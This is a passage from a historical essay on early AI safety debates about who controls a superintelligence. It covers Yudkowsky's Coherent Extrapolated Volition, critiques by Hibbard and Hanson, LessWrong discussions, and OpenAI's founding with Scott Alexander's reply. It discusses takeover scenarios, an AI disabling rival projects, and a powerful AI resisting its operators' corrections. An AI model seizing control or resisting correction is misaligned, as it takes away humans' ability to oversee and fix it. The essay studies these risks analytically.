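To explain why people would have no motive to fight, Yudkowsky introduced Dennis, who thinks it only fair that he should own the world. He invited readers to advise him on how to treat Dennis, but said he would delete their own names from the advice before he looked at it. Under this rule, a reader who secretly wants the world for herself cannot ask for it, so the best she can do is tell Yudkowsky not to listen to people like Dennis. If everybody reasons this way, they will settle for equal treatment. Nobody then needs to seize the AI, because a rival who builds it will give them the same share. CEV was meant to make it unimportant who controls the AI, as programmer independence had been meant to do in 2001.

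This is a good argument for bystanders, who are unlikely ever to control an AI and should be glad of an equal share. But if Dennis owns the computer, he doesn't need to advise anybody. Yudkowsky seems to have noticed this, because he went on to ask whether the remaining projects would have anything to fight over if "we filter out all the AI projects run by Dennises" and those that lacked moral caution. He said he didn't know, and he didn't say who would do the filtering.

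### "What if al-Qaeda programmers write an AI?"

People occasionally asked Yudkowsky what would happen if terrorists programmed an AI, and he was not sure why they thought this was an objection to the Singularity Institute's work. He answered that the solar system would fill up with "tiny copies of the Qur'an". He expected an AI trained to make humans smile to fill it with tiny smiley faces instead, and he added sarcastically that the Qur'ans were much more worrisome, although everybody would be dead in either case.

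In "Coherent Extrapolated Volition", Yudkowsky said he would worry about terrorists after he stopped worrying about clever, well-meaning young academics with millions in venture capital. The outcome would be "exactly the same" with either group, and the academic and corporate researchers were "far more likely to do it first". He thought people who forgot this would use terrorists as an excuse to go back to "screaming about politics", which he said feels like progress to minds that evolved in tribes of two hundred people.

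Coherent Extrapolated Volition makes the plainest early argument for setting the rogue-developer problem aside. If nobody can specify an AI's values, the builder's motives make no difference to the result, and well-meaning researchers are the people to warn if they are ahead in the race to build AI.

Yudkowsky was surely right that al-Qaeda was unlikely to build AGI first, but al-Qaeda is an easy case. The US Defense Department was already paying for AI research, as he knew from his exchange with Stephen Reed two years earlier. If someone had asked him about generals or chief executives, he could still have said that the outcome would be the same, but not that they were unlikely to build AGI first.

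Because he disliked politics, Yudkowsky required anyone who wanted to argue on SL4 about what CEV would produce to donate to the institute: $10 for 48 hours, $200 for a year, or $1,000 for a pass until the Singularity. Pointing out problems with the proposal remained free, but he promised to bill people who tried to disguise speculation as a problem.

### Terrorists who could succeed

Yudkowsky then considered more capable terrorists, brilliant enough to build the first AI and solve the technical problems of Friendly AI. He argued that humanity would not automatically be doomed, because people who got that far would have to be cautious and good at catching their own mistakes. They would still want to destroy Israel and the United States, but they would also fear ruining the future of Islam through an error they could not see.

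One of the terrorist programmers asks the others to imagine that an atheistic American Jew, someone much like Yudkowsky, is writing a superintelligence. What could they tell him to keep him from ruining the future of Islam? He would ignore any advice to study the Qur'an. They need advice so general that he might take it, and they can persuade him by pointing out that he would want them to follow it too. Yudkowsky thought this would lead them to CEV. They would tell him to distrust his present self, extrapolate a wiser one, and include the whole world, since they could not expect him to include only Muslims. They could accept the plan themselves because they would expect a wiser humanity to convert to Islam.

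The argument might work on a fanatic who worries about being wrong. But Friendly AI mostly requires caution about whether the machine will do what its builders want. An engineer can check a missile's guidance system repeatedly without doubting the choice of target. Dennis is even harder to persuade, because he simply wants the world and is not worried about being wrong.

Yudkowsky also considered what the terrorists would do if they saw the predicted outcome. He thought a project might need a "Last Judge", who would look at the outcome and return only a yes or a no. He hoped al-Qaeda's programmers would use a lot of safeguards at this step, because they would be tempted to meddle if they discovered that everyone would end up an atheist. In Arbital's version, ancient Greeks look at the result and are horrified to find no glorious deaths in combat. If they virtuously refuse to look, they may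 miss a bug that turns their world into paperclips. Checking the output protects against developers' carelessness, but it also lets self-interested developers overrule everybody else.

### An illustration with two probabilities

Some invented numbers show when it makes sense to put accidents first. Let *s* be the chance that the builder of the first superintelligence can give it the values he intends, and let *m* be the chance that he has bad intentions. If *s* and *m* are independent, the chance of an accident is 1 − *s* and the chance of deliberate harm is *s* × *m*. With *m* at 0.1, the results are:

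| Chance of specifying values (*s*) | Accident (1 − *s*) | Deliberate harm (*s* × *m*) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.001 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.095 |

The two dangers are equal when *s* = 1/(1 + *m*), which is about 0.91 here. In 2004 nobody knew how to specify an AI's values, so *s* was close to zero and Yudkowsky's ordering was right by a wide margin. The ordering reverses once *s* rises above 0.91, or above about 0.83 if *m* is 0.2, which matches his guess in 2000 that 80 per cent of AI scientists meant well.

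These numbers, like Yudkowsky's guesses in 2000, support working on competence first. The chance of a good outcome is *s* × (1 − *m*). With *m* at 0.1, raising *s* by one percentage point helps more than lowering *m* by the same amount, as long as *s* is below 0.9. But laws and inspectorates take years to set up, so it would be a mistake to wait until *s* reaches 0.9 before starting work on lowering *m*.

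All this assumes that a single AI decides everything, that every badly specified AI kills everyone, that every ill-intentioned builder who can specify values does harm, and that the two disasters are equally bad. Some of these assumptions bias the comparison. If a dictatorship is only half as bad as extinction, the dangers become equal at an *s* of about 0.95. An AI too weak to decide everything could still help a tyrant, a harm the formula omits.

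In his argument about the brilliant terrorists, Yudkowsky in effect denies that *s* and *m* are independent. If skill brings moral caution, so that only 1 per cent of the builders who can specify values have bad intentions, accidents remain the larger danger until *s* reaches 0.99. But if such projects attract people who want power, and half of the builders who can specify values have bad intentions, deliberate misuse becomes the larger one when *s* passes 0.67.

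### Hibbard's critique

Hibbard's *Critique of the SIAI Collective Volition Theory* (2005) called the proposal an improvement on the Singularity Institute's earlier guidelines because it no longer depended on undefined words like "valid" and "good". Hibbard thought it still discounted politics. He thought the passage about fighting over the initial dynamic was confused, but took it to mean that designers with good and evil intentions were equally likely to produce an unFriendly AI. He saw the implied remedy as the institute building an AI before anyone else, which he found hard to imagine when its competitors included Google, IBM, Microsoft, the US Defense Department and the Japanese government.

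Even if the institute won, Hibbard expected the US government to take over the project and threaten its staff with prison if they continued or published their work. He said the government had done this to George Davida, a professor in Milwaukee who applied for a patent on an encryption device in 1977. Hibbard admitted that officials had since largely given up suppressing cryptography. But by Yudkowsky's account, a superintelligence would determine the outcome long before officials could change their policy.

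The objection is strong because CEV restrains only programmers who have already agreed to it. A government that seized the project could keep the technical work and replace the list of people whose wishes count.

Hibbard also pointed out that if the institute shut its AI down because humanity's wishes did not cohere, somebody else would build one by another method. He thought the institute would lose any political campaign to stop them, since voters would be enjoying the benefits of ever more intelligent software. Yudkowsky had said that humanity would be "no worse off than before" if a project stopped in time. That is true of the direct effects of the AI that shuts down, but other projects would have had more time to catch up.

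Hibbard thought CEV otherwise resembled his own plan for an AI that adds up everyone's happiness. The main difference, he thought, was that he wanted a continuing exchange between the AI and living people, while the institute wanted to calculate a final answer in advance. This was a little unfair to Yudkowsky, who expected the first answer to be replaced and direct voting to grow.

In *Iterated Collective Volition Extrapolation*, Goertzel (2005) shared the worry about leaving living people out. He pointed out that the same person might end up with very different values depending on the surroundings he grew wiser in. He was not comfortable with an AI that averaged the resulting values across all plausible surroundings, even if a Last Judge could veto the result. He suggested letting humanity study the first extrapolation, extrapolating again from the people who had studied it, and repeating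 this until successive answers roughly agreed. He offered the idea mostly for amusement, since he thought an accurate extrapolator would be far harder to build than a superhuman AI.

### Who counts

Yudkowsky wanted to extrapolate the volition of every living human. Arbital defends this partly as the obvious place to draw the line, and partly on the political ground that the dead and other mammals cannot get angry or withdraw their support from the project. *In favour of a selective CEV initial dynamic* grants that including everyone is the natural choice but argues for starting with a chosen group. That would bring back the quarrel CEV was supposed to prevent, because somebody would have to choose the group.

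A commenter on Arbital's account thought that equal shares would also start a quarrel. Giving everyone the same weight greatly reduces the influence of researchers, investors and regulators, the people best able to build or block an AI. The commenter argued that the natural way to leave nobody with a reason to defect is to give each person enough influence to keep them cooperating. That would be less fair, but it would better account for self-interested developers.

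Including everyone also means including cruel people. In 2004 Yudkowsky imagined that 80 per cent of extrapolated humanity might turn out to be selfish and vote to exclude the other 20 per cent. He called this a real possibility but refused to write in a rule against it, since that would amount to taking over the world himself. Arbital later proposed that the AI extrapolate the people who had contributed to the project, weighted by their contribution, and let this group veto the result. After a veto, the AI would try again without the parts of people that would ignore everyone else if they had unchecked power. If the group vetoed that too, the AI would shut down. This would work well if the contributors were decent, but a self-interested billionaire who paid for most of the project would have most of the weight in the veto.

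In a note added in 2023, Yudkowsky discussed a further problem, found by Thomas Cederborg, with one way of settling conflicts. Bostrom had suggested that the parties bargain, and that if they failed to agree, each would have an equal chance of becoming dictator. Suppose 1 per cent of people sincerely want to create a hell for everybody else, and hell is 100 times as bad as heaven is good. Without a deal, the others can expect 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 100 = −0.01, which is worse than nothing, so they would hand over the entire future in return for not being harmed. Yudkowsky agreed that this ruled out the method, and wrote that anyone who could not reliably spot such a flaw, possibly including himself, was not smart enough to implement CEV. Under this method, a malicious minority could gain control of the future even if a well-meaning team built the AI and it worked as designed.

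### The builder has to choose it

Nothing in CEV obliges a builder to use it. A utilitarian critique titled *CEV* predicts that it will almost certainly never happen, because power politics, economics and Darwinian selection decide the fate of the world, not moral philosophers. Nate Soares, a colleague of Yudkowsky's at MIRI, had remarked that "it shouldn't matter who does the job". In the discussion of *The goal should be to cause the future to be great*, one participant called this "literally false" and another defended it. The remark may be true of people who would all choose something like CEV, but it is false of a group that includes Dennis.

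Arbital presents CEV as something that people can agree on now for others to carry out later, and suggests commitment mechanisms or checks and balances to hold the eventual builders to the agreement. Yudkowsky offered no such checks in 2004, and designing them is the kind of political work he had told his readers to put off.

### Yudkowsky's later view

According to Wikipedia's *Friendly artificial intelligence*, the institute once had a research programme to make CEV precise enough to program. Yudkowsky later stopped regarding it as a goal for the first AI. According to Arbital, the first advanced system should be a "Task AGI", which carries out a limited job, and CEV is a possible target for the second. In MIRI's *AGI Ruin*, a 2022 list of reasons to expect disaster, Yudkowsky called CEV "unworkable" as a first attempt because human values are too complicated to teach an AI without a chance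 to try again. He thought an AI that accepts correction from its operators also looked unworkable, though less so.

Postponing CEV weakens its answer to the question of who controls the AI. The AI in the 2004 essay was supposed to represent everyone from the start, but a Task AGI does the job its operators give it. Until a second AI implements CEV, everyone else depends on the intentions of whoever chooses the tasks.

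Yudkowsky and Soares returned to the subject in *Aligned to whom?*, a companion page to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They still favour extrapolating the volition of all living humans if anyone ever learns to aim a superintelligence, but they call the question "moot" for now because nobody can get any particular goal into an AI. They describe superintelligence as "a suicide button, and not a genie in a lamp", and warn world leaders that treating it as a prize would start a race that kills everyone. In 2004 Yudkowsky had hoped that a fair goal would remove the motive to race. Now he and Soares want governments to stop because no goal will work, an argument that would persuade self-interested rulers only if they believed it.

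## Good intentions as the main danger: the essay of 2006 and the debate of 2008

In early June 2006 Yudkowsky sent SL4 and several other mailing lists drafts of two chapters for a book on global disasters. He called the one about AI the new standard introduction to Friendly AI and asked people to link to it instead of *Creating Friendly AI*. The chapter came out as *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (2008) in *Global Catastrophic Risks*, which Bostrom and Cirkovic (2008) edited for Oxford University Press.

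The other chapter, Yudkowsky's *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgment of global risks* (2006), was about errors of judgement. It begins with the premise that few people would want to destroy the world, which both chapters share and which Yudkowsky had already put to Hibbard in 2003. He added that even faceless corporations and meddling governments "require a world" in which to pursue goals such as profit and order. He concluded that if anyone does destroy the Earth, it will probably be by mistake.

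In the draft on AI, Yudkowsky (2006) compared a catastrophic AI to a button that hardly anyone would push knowing what it did, but that people might push if they were sure it did something else. He wrote that by far the greatest danger of AI was that "people conclude too early that they understand it". He feared that researchers would assemble a working system from parts they did not deeply understand and feel sure that it would be friendly. He did not think that not knowing how to make an AI friendly was deadly in itself, as long as researchers knew that they didn't know.

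### Two ways to fail with good intentions

Yudkowsky divided failed attempts to build a Friendly AI into two overlapping kinds. In a philosophical failure, the developers try to build the wrong thing, so humanity does not benefit even if they succeed. In a technical failure, they misunderstand their own code, and the AI does not work as they think it does.

Yudkowsky's example of philosophical failure was the early communists. They were honest, intelligent idealists who expected workers to have shorter hours and better lives, and they could not yet learn from the history of the Soviet Union. A programmer who builds an AI to bring about his favourite political system could make the same mistake. Yudkowsky pointed out that the choice of communism combines a factual belief, that people will be happier and richer under it, with a value judgement, that this would be good. If the programmer writes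 only the choice into the AI, the AI has no factual belief to revise when people turn out to be miserable. If he gives it the value and sound methods of reasoning, it can find out that he was wrong. In the same way, an AI built before Copernicus could have worked out that the Earth goes round the Sun.

Yudkowsky also warned against blaming every tragedy on evil or unusually stupid people, because readers who do this will see, correctly, that they are neither and decide that it could never happen to them. This is a good practical reason to write about well-meaning builders, since an essay might stop a careless researcher who thinks warnings are for other people but will not dissuade a would-be tyrant.

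Yudkowsky illustrated technical failure with a famous, possibly apocryphal story about a neural network that the US Army trained to spot camouflaged tanks. It did well on the researchers' photographs but no better than chance on new ones. The pictures with tanks were taken on cloudy days and those without on sunny days, so the network had learned to recognise the weather. Yudkowsky thought an AI that had learned to value human smiles could go wrong in the same way, but that nobody would find out until it was too powerful to correct.

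In both examples the builders mean well. Suppose instead that a general has an AI built to keep him in power, and it does so. There is no technical failure, because the AI works as he intended. It does not benefit humanity, but he was not trying to build a Friendly AI. Yudkowsky's advice about separating facts from values would not change his mind, because he is not mistaken about the facts.

Yudkowsky's account of the first superintelligence also omits the general. He described a "first-mover effect", in which the outcome depends on whichever AI first passes some threshold. For instance, one AI might solve protein folding three days before its rival, and so reach nanotechnology six hours earlier and disable the rival's research. He assumed that the first AI could wipe out humanity if it was unFriendly, or protect humanity from hostile AIs if it was Friendly. He did not consider a first AI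 that keeps everyone alive but under the general's rule.

The communist example could have led him there. Yudkowsky mentioned that other motives may have come into play once the communists had power and it corrupted them, but he treated the first idealists' failure to predict this as one more of their mistakes. The people who ran the Soviet Union were often not the people who had first imagined it, and some of them got much of what they wanted.

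### Hibbard objects to the example

The smiling faces came from Hibbard, whose 2003 draft law relied on machines that recognise human happiness. Yudkowsky quoted an earlier version of the idea, from a 2001 journal article, in which engineers hard-wire a way of recognising happiness into intelligent machines as their basic values. He objected much as he had before, asking whether such an AI would fill the galaxy with tiny molecular smiley faces.

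Hibbard complained, and on 6 June Yudkowsky explained why he had singled Hibbard out. The book's editors wanted Yudkowsky to quote particular people, and Hibbard had published in a peer-reviewed journal what others had said only in conversation or by email. Yudkowsky admitted that such criticism is awkward, because researchers obviously don't believe that their own proposals will destroy the world. Hibbard wrote on 15 June that he had never doubted Yudkowsky's honesty.

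Yudkowsky and Hibbard disagreed about whether an AI intelligent enough to rule the world could mistake a smiley face for a person. Yudkowsky answered that the AI need not be fooled for the problem to arise. In a passage that Hibbard quoted in his reply, Yudkowsky imagined training an AI on three smiles, marked as good, and twelve pictures of dogs, cats, boats and a car, marked as bad. Later it meets smiley faces for the first time. Counting them as smiles fits the training pictures just as well as leaving them out. The programmers want them left out, but the pictures don't convey this, and a cleverer AI would have the same pictures. Hibbard replied that an AI could learn to classify things as people do if its reward for classifying depended on agreeing with them, and people agree that a smiley face is not a human being.

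Hibbard had by then given up the idea of building in fixed values, and said he would intervene if anyone tried to build a superintelligence from his 2001 article. Yudkowsky called his own *Creating Friendly AI* "a legitimate example of what not to do" and could not think offhand of any positive proposal in it that he still considered correct. Both men had therefore abandoned designs they had published in good faith five years earlier. These cases support the essay's main claim better than the example of the communists does, because nobody can blame either design on malice or greed.

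The flaw in Hibbard's design does not settle his 2003 argument with Yudkowsky over who would choose an AI's values. Yudkowsky complained that Hibbard seemed to think Friendly AI was fairly easy in theory and that "the main issue is political", but the flaw does not make the political problem any smaller.

### Yudkowsky's own mistake

In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* (2008), Yudkowsky described how he had come to fear people like himself. He wrote that in late 2002 he had looked back at the AI he proposed in 1997 and seen what it would really have done. He concluded that someone could follow the rules of science, be "a nice person" and run the best available project, and still get everybody killed.

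The experience also changed how he thought about rivals. AI researchers often told him that if they slowed down to work on safety, projects that cared nothing for it would get there first. He suspected that they took the risk of being beaten seriously, but not the risk of killing six billion people by their own mistake. He had once made the same argument, and now thought he had been comparing himself with competitors when he should have been looking at the problem.

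A commenter whom another reader addressed as Shane Legg objected that solving Friendliness would probably take longer than building the first powerful AGI, so a team that insisted on solving it first was unlikely to build AGI before its rivals. Another reader replied that there is no point in reaching a bad outcome sooner. That is a good reason for a careful team not to rush, but if the first commenter was right, the careful team's intentions would not determine what happened.

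### Hanson's "act of war"

By 2008, Hanson and Yudkowsky, who had argued in 2000 about trusting AI engineers, were writing on the same blog, Overcoming Bias. That November they began a debate about how fast an AI could improve itself. MIRI later published the debate as a book (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*).

Hanson began with UberTool, an imaginary company that secretly uses its own tools to make better tools until it can "take over the world". The closest real case he knew was Douglas Engelbart, whose team gave the first public demonstration of the computer mouse in 1968 and lost most of its funding a few years later. If a small team could win everything this way, Hanson asked, shouldn't the rest of the world have worried about how friendly Engelbart's team was? He then listed what makes such a victory more or less likely, including information leaks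 and anti-trust law. Yudkowsky protested that this was not what he meant by "unFriendly". An AI more powerful than everything else could be perfectly Friendly if it did not kill people or tell them what to do. Hanson's question about how much power one competitor would have did not address Yudkowsky's concern, which was how the winner would use it.

At the end of November Hanson warned that people who expect the winner of a technological race to take everything may start to behave as if they were at war, and that careless talk could bring this about. Yudkowsky replied that some technologies, by their nature, can let one project take over the world even if everyone has been sharing their progress, and he thought AI was one of them. He gave the example of an unFriendly AI that would gain 10 units of value from sharing its technology and trading, but 1,000 from taking over the universe, and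 so would take over. The same reasoning could apply to a self-interested developer who controlled the AI.

Hanson then wrote of Yudkowsky's own plans that telling the world you are building an AI which will take it over "sounds to me like a declaration of total war". He allowed that the AI might not favour its makers, and that other projects might have forced them to act. Yudkowsky answered that anyone fighting a total war should at least have stabbed somebody in the throat, whereas he cooperated with the world every time he went to the supermarket. Hanson compared the project to a human stepping on an ant. The human isn't trying very hard, but it might well seem like total war to the ant, and a human who underestimated what the ant could do in return "could be in for a world of hurt".

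On 9 December Hanson supported Yudkowsky by quoting a newspaper article about experiments in which people judged a tragedy to be worse if somebody had caused it on purpose. He suggested that this bias would make people worry too much about evil intent in the future and too little about accidents. Yudkowsky agreed, saying that people kept asking him about Islamic terrorists building an AI instead of trying to understand how well-intentioned projects go wrong. The bias is a reason to distrust a gut feeling that villains are the main danger, but it does not show how dangerous they are. People can check their fears of terrorism and road accidents against the number of deaths, but Yudkowsky had written in the 2006 draft that there were no such statistics for AI.

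Two days later Yudkowsky set out his position as a list. He wrote that the "good guys" have a Friendly AI work out what humanity as a whole would want on reflection, rather than giving it their own values. This is the CEV plan of 2004. "Good intentions are not only common, they're cheap", he wrote, and the story "isn't about good versus evil". In his view, careful researchers differ from others because they understand how a single misstep could be fatal.

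Hanson replied that a person can love Suzy, or love whichever woman a panel of judges selects, and that either way the love is his own. He granted that Yudkowsky's procedure for combining everyone's wishes might well be a better thing to love, but said many people would still see Yudkowsky's attempt to put them under its control as "an act of war against them".

Yudkowsky answered that someone who volunteers to cut a pie into three equal shares is not on the same moral level as someone who grabs all of it, even though both are doing what they want. He added that Hanson's reasoning would make George Washington a tyrant who happened to want democracy.

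### Whether Yudkowsky answered him

The pie example is a good answer to the accusation that Yudkowsky wanted to rule the world. But Hanson had also predicted how other people would react, and people can go to war even over a fair plan. A government that heard about the project would have to decide whether to believe the programmers. It might not understand their code, and a developer who did want to rule the world would also say that his AI was fair to everyone.

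Hanson pointed out that if the AI took two years to become unbeatable and outsiders noticed it after one, they would have a year to destroy it. Yudkowsky replied that keeping a secret for two years was difficult but not unheard of. Readers of *What I Think, If Not Why*, the post with his list, argued about this for years. One asked what would happen if an insider threatened to go public unless the team changed the AI's instructions to suit him. Others pointed to Apple and hedge funds as evidence that organisations can keep secrets, or thought the public would dismiss the insider as a crackpot. If they were right, a rogue developer could keep his project secret just as easily.

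Another reader predicted an arms race. Any group that disliked the first project would try to finish its own first, and would put off worrying about friendliness. He expected governments to run these projects, and imagined the cast of *Dr. Strangelove* telling the programmers how to design the AI. On this view, announcing a benevolent project's plans could create the rogue developers its members fear.

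In his last post in the exchange, on 15 December, Yudkowsky asked Hanson what he would do with unlimited power. Hanson described a dozen people standing around a ring that makes whoever grabs it first all-powerful. He said he would grab it if they could not agree on a deal and he thought he would use it better than the person about to take it. He accepted that the others might consider this an act of war and kill him before he reached it.

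Nobody in Hanson's story has to be wicked. If each of the twelve people thinks he is 80 per cent likely to use the ring well and anyone else is 70 per cent likely to, all twelve will try to grab it. (Yudkowsky gave these figures in 2000 for the good intentions of AI scientists and of people in the street.) The categories in Yudkowsky's essay do not cover this danger, because the harm comes from a fight among well-meaning people before anyone has built a faulty AI. CEV was supposed to prevent the fight by giving everyone the same share, but that works only if they trust whoever gets the ring to carry it out.

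Hanson had no better plan than Yudkowsky's. He agreed that if nobody could prevent other people's attempts, the only reasonable strategy was to try to be first with a friendly AI, and he approved of Yudkowsky's working on it. He mainly doubted that an AI would ever improve so fast, and worried that the idea would distract people from more likely problems. So Hanson did not press his point about war, but Yudkowsky never really answered it. MIRI later moved away from its plan to build a world-altering Friendly AI. *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI* attributes this mainly to new evidence of how hard the technical problem was.

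### "Halfway on purpose"

Some of the sharpest criticism came from LessWrong, the discussion site Yudkowsky started in 2009. *Why a Human (Or Group of Humans) Might Create UnFriendly AI Halfway On Purpose*, a post online by May 2012, quoted his remark that anyone who destroys the Earth will probably do it by mistake. The post fully agreed but pointed out that people can do enormous harm without destroying the world. Whoever controlled the first superintelligence might use it selfishly at everyone else's expense.

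They would do this only "halfway on purpose", because they would persuade themselves that they were helping. The author argued that evolution has given people rules of behaviour that depend on circumstances, including one to exploit others when they are sure of getting away with it. People who have never been in that position cannot know what they would do, so their sincere belief that they would be careful with unlimited power is very weak evidence that they would be. As evidence the post cited wartime atrocities by apparently ordinary soldiers, Milgram's experiments on obedience and the Stanford Prison Experiment. Critics have since badly undermined the Stanford study, and a commenter noted that a fair number of Milgram's subjects refused to go on, but the history of war is reason enough to take the argument seriously.

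This undermines Yudkowsky's reassurance more than talk of terrorists does. Even if he was right that most AI researchers have good intentions, they might not keep them after succeeding. The author thought the Singularity Institute was unlikely to build such an AI, and expected an organisation like IBM, Google or the US Defense Department to back any first mover. But he called it "an absolutely crazy strategy" for any group to seek unlimited power before asking whether there was a safe way to give it to anyone.

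One commenter objected that people who managed to make an AI serve themselves would have built a Friendly AI, since the hard part is getting it to serve anybody. He thought they would more likely fail and the AI would kill everyone, including them. Another replied that "abandoning the 99%" might not count as beneficial to humans. An AI that serves only its owners is not Friendly in the institute's sense. The confusion is understandable, because "Friendly" had come to mean both an AI that does what its builders want and one that is good for everyone.

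Commenters also suggested that a team could settle the AI's goals before the team had any power that might corrupt it, preferably with other people watching. Or it could hand the final decision to somebody else, though another commenter asked why the team would trust that person's judgement above its own. A third commenter thought that a rational programmer would use his own extrapolated wishes instead of humanity's wherever the two conflicted. The suggested remedies would not stop a programmer who had planned to do that from the start.

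Econlib (2016) published a reply to Yudkowsky that reversed his ordering of the dangers. Its author found it plausible that AIs would be dangerous, but only because "many governments will create un-nice AIs on purpose". He found this no scarier than the un-nice governments that already existed.

### The Supreme Emperor of the Universe

Before the Singularity Institute changed its name, a LessWrong user posted *Questions for a Friendly AI FAQ*, a plan for a long FAQ with questions sorted into five groups. The nine questions on open problems covered subjects such as decision theory and how an AI could preserve its goals. None of the questions in the plan was about the motives of the people who would build the AI.

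A commenter offered questions from an older FAQ that he had worked on with Tom McCabe. As far as he could remember, people had really asked all of them. Several were about the builders, including how to stop an AI from becoming a tool of the group that built it, whether power-hungry organisations would race to use AI to dominate the world, and whether a Friendly AI might help only the rich. Another was whether the work should be open source, so that outsiders could check that nobody was hijacking it "to make some guy Supreme Emperor of the Universe". The commenter said that he and McCabe had never managed to write very good answers.

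Open source would offer some protection, and Hibbard proposed it for much the same reason. But outsiders would also need to know that the project was running the code it had published, and a would-be emperor could copy the code and change whom it obeyed. Another commenter in the thread wanted the FAQ to say what would happen if the source code leaked to "a less scrupulous team".

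## The founding of OpenAI (2015) and the fear of an AI dictator

People on LessWrong had suggested open-source code as a way to stop anyone from using an AI to become a dictator. In December 2015 a group of Silicon Valley investors and engineers founded OpenAI, a laboratory based on a similar idea. Its co-chairs were Elon Musk, who ran Tesla and SpaceX, and Sam Altman, who ran Y Combinator, a firm that funds start-ups. Ilya Sutskever, who came from Google, was research director, and Greg Brockman was chief technology officer.

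Their private emails show that they were worried about Google. Many became public through a lawsuit Musk later brought, and *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* collects them. On 25 May 2015 Altman told Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, so it would be good for "someone other than Google" to do it first. Google had bought the London laboratory DeepMind the year before. Demis Hassabis ran it, and one of his co-founders was Shane Legg, who had suggested the name "artificial general intelligence" to Goertzel.

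A month later Altman proposed a mission: "to create the first general AI and use it for individual empowerment". To keep AGI out of one company's hands, a foundation would own the technology and use it for the good of the world. This first plan would have given control of AGI to five men, Altman, Musk, Bill Gates and two other technology founders, who would decide what the good of the world meant where that was unclear. Musk replied, "Agree on all".

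The public version was less exclusive. On 11 December OpenAI (2015) announced that AI should be "an extension of individual human wills" and "as broadly and evenly distributed as possible". *OpenAI Announced* (Conn, 2015) reproduces the press release with "as is possible safely" in place of "as possible", and MIT Technology Review's *A Billion-Dollar Effort to Make a Kinder AI* (2015) quotes the same wording. The word "safely" is missing from OpenAI's page today.

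The backers pledged $1 billion. Musk had told Brockman that $100 million would sound hopeless next to what Google and Facebook were spending, and had promised to cover whatever others didn't give. OpenAI said it received much less, with under $45 million from Musk and a little over $90 million from everyone else (Fortune, 2024).

### Dr. Evil

The journalist Steven Levy asked Altman and Musk whether they would be empowering a Dr. Evil who used their work. Musk called it an excellent question that they had debated quite a bit. Altman answered that most humans are good and together can contain the bad ones, and that likewise "many, many AIs, will work to stop the occasional bad actors". He was more afraid of a single AI a billion times more powerful than anything else, because nothing could counteract it if it went "off the rails" or Dr. Evil got hold of it.

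Altman was worried about accidents as well as villains, and he thought the same remedy would work for both. Like Yudkowsky in 2000, he assumed that most people mean well, but he concluded that no team should win outright, whereas Yudkowsky had concluded that people could trust whichever team won.

The blogger Scott Alexander quoted and attacked this exchange on 17 December 2015 in Slate Star Codex's *Should AI Be Open?*. He began with a fable in which some far-sighted people in 1920 worry that one country will monopolise the atomic bomb, so they invent a bomb that anyone can build from Model T Ford parts. If the builder makes a mistake, it destroys the hemisphere. They post the instructions to every household in the world, and within a week both hemispheres are destroyed.

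Alexander answered Levy's question by saying that if Dr. Evil used a superintelligent AI, people should "cry tears of joy and declare victory", because anybody having usable control over the first superintelligence would be far more than they had any right to expect. Leitl had made the same argument in 2000 when he said that nobody can use a god, and Yudkowsky had made it in 2004 when he said that terrorists and well-meaning academics would both kill everyone. Both had argued that the villain would fail, and Alexander added that if he succeeded, it would mean somebody had solved value specification.

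That would be good news about the engineering, but Alexander was talking about the *first* superintelligence, and if its owner can take over the world, better people may never get to use the same methods. He partly conceded this later in the essay. If an AI could quickly become stronger than the US military while still behaving as its owner wished, he wrote, "then we actually do have to worry about Dr. Evil", and nobody should give him the research. When progress is that fast, publishing is a mistake whether the danger is an accident or deliberate misuse.

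### Dr. Good and Dr. Amoral

Alexander thought the contest that mattered was between two other hypothetical developers. Dr. Good understands that a badly designed AI could destroy humanity, and will test his for as long as it takes. Dr. Amoral doesn't worry about this and saves time by skipping the tests, so he "will win any fair fight". The hope had been that the best researchers would all join Dr. Good.

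Yudkowsky had relied on that hope in 2001, but he had expected Friendliness to take less than a tenth of the work. Alexander imagined years of testing, which would give a developer who skipped it a much bigger advantage.

Alexander wrote that openness lets the most careless person in the world set the speed of research. In his example, if Dr. Good publishes what he has learned, he loses the lead his better researchers gave him. Dr. Amoral downloads the plans and switches the machine on while Dr. Good is still testing it. Yudkowsky had turned away from open source by 2000, partly because of what outsiders might do with an early seed AI. Hibbard argued for open source in *Open Source AI*, for reasons close to Altman's.

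Alexander accepted that OpenAI's plan made sense if AI improved slowly and was easy to control. There would then be many AIs of about equal ability, and people would have to worry about who owned them. Goertzel had explained the quarrel between Hibbard and the Singularity Institute in much the same way in 2003. But Alexander thought a hard takeoff was a serious possibility. He imagined a scale of intelligence on which cows score 90, chimpanzees 99, *Homo erectus* 99.9 and modern humans 100. The last tenth of a point is enough to turn a species that lions often eat into one that passes laws to protect them. He suggested that if engineers can build an AI as intelligent as a cow, reaching human level may only take more hardware.

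He also thought the founders had forgotten how hard it is to make a computer do what its owner means. Google Maps occasionally sends drivers over a cliff, and Google then fixes the error. A more powerful AI might resist being fixed, just as people would resist if aliens said they had meant humans to eat their children and offered to insert the missing gene. Yudkowsky's external reference semantics had been an attempt to prevent that resistance.

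### One dangerous AI among many

Invented numbers can illustrate the disagreement between Altman and Alexander. Suppose twenty laboratories have the plans for a superintelligence, and each independently has a 10 per cent chance of building a dangerous one. The chance that at least one does is 88 per cent, but the chance that more than half do is less than one in a million. Altman is right if the other AIs can contain a dangerous one. But if a single dangerous AI can kill everyone before the others react, Alexander is right, and a single secretive laboratory, with its 10 per cent risk, would be much safer.

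Altman's remedy also works better against malicious owners than against accidents, because twenty owners will probably not all be malicious. If twenty laboratories download the same design, however, they may all copy the same mistake, and the AIs that were supposed to contain the faulty one would share its fault.

Alexander quickly dismissed the harm that a selfish owner might do. He expected the government to break up any company that grew too powerful, as it had threatened to do with Microsoft. He even accepted the possibility that a company might secretly build an AI stronger than the government, writing, "So Google takes over the world? Fine." He would have preferred constitutional government, but didn't think a corporate takeover was comparable to the probable destruction of the human race.

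This argument relies on a government to restrain companies, but a government can also be a self-interested developer, as Hibbard had warned. Alexander's evidence about governments was that the United States mostly did not press its advantage when it was the only country with nuclear weapons. That is one example, and he made an exception for Hiroshima and Nagasaki.

### Sutskever's reply

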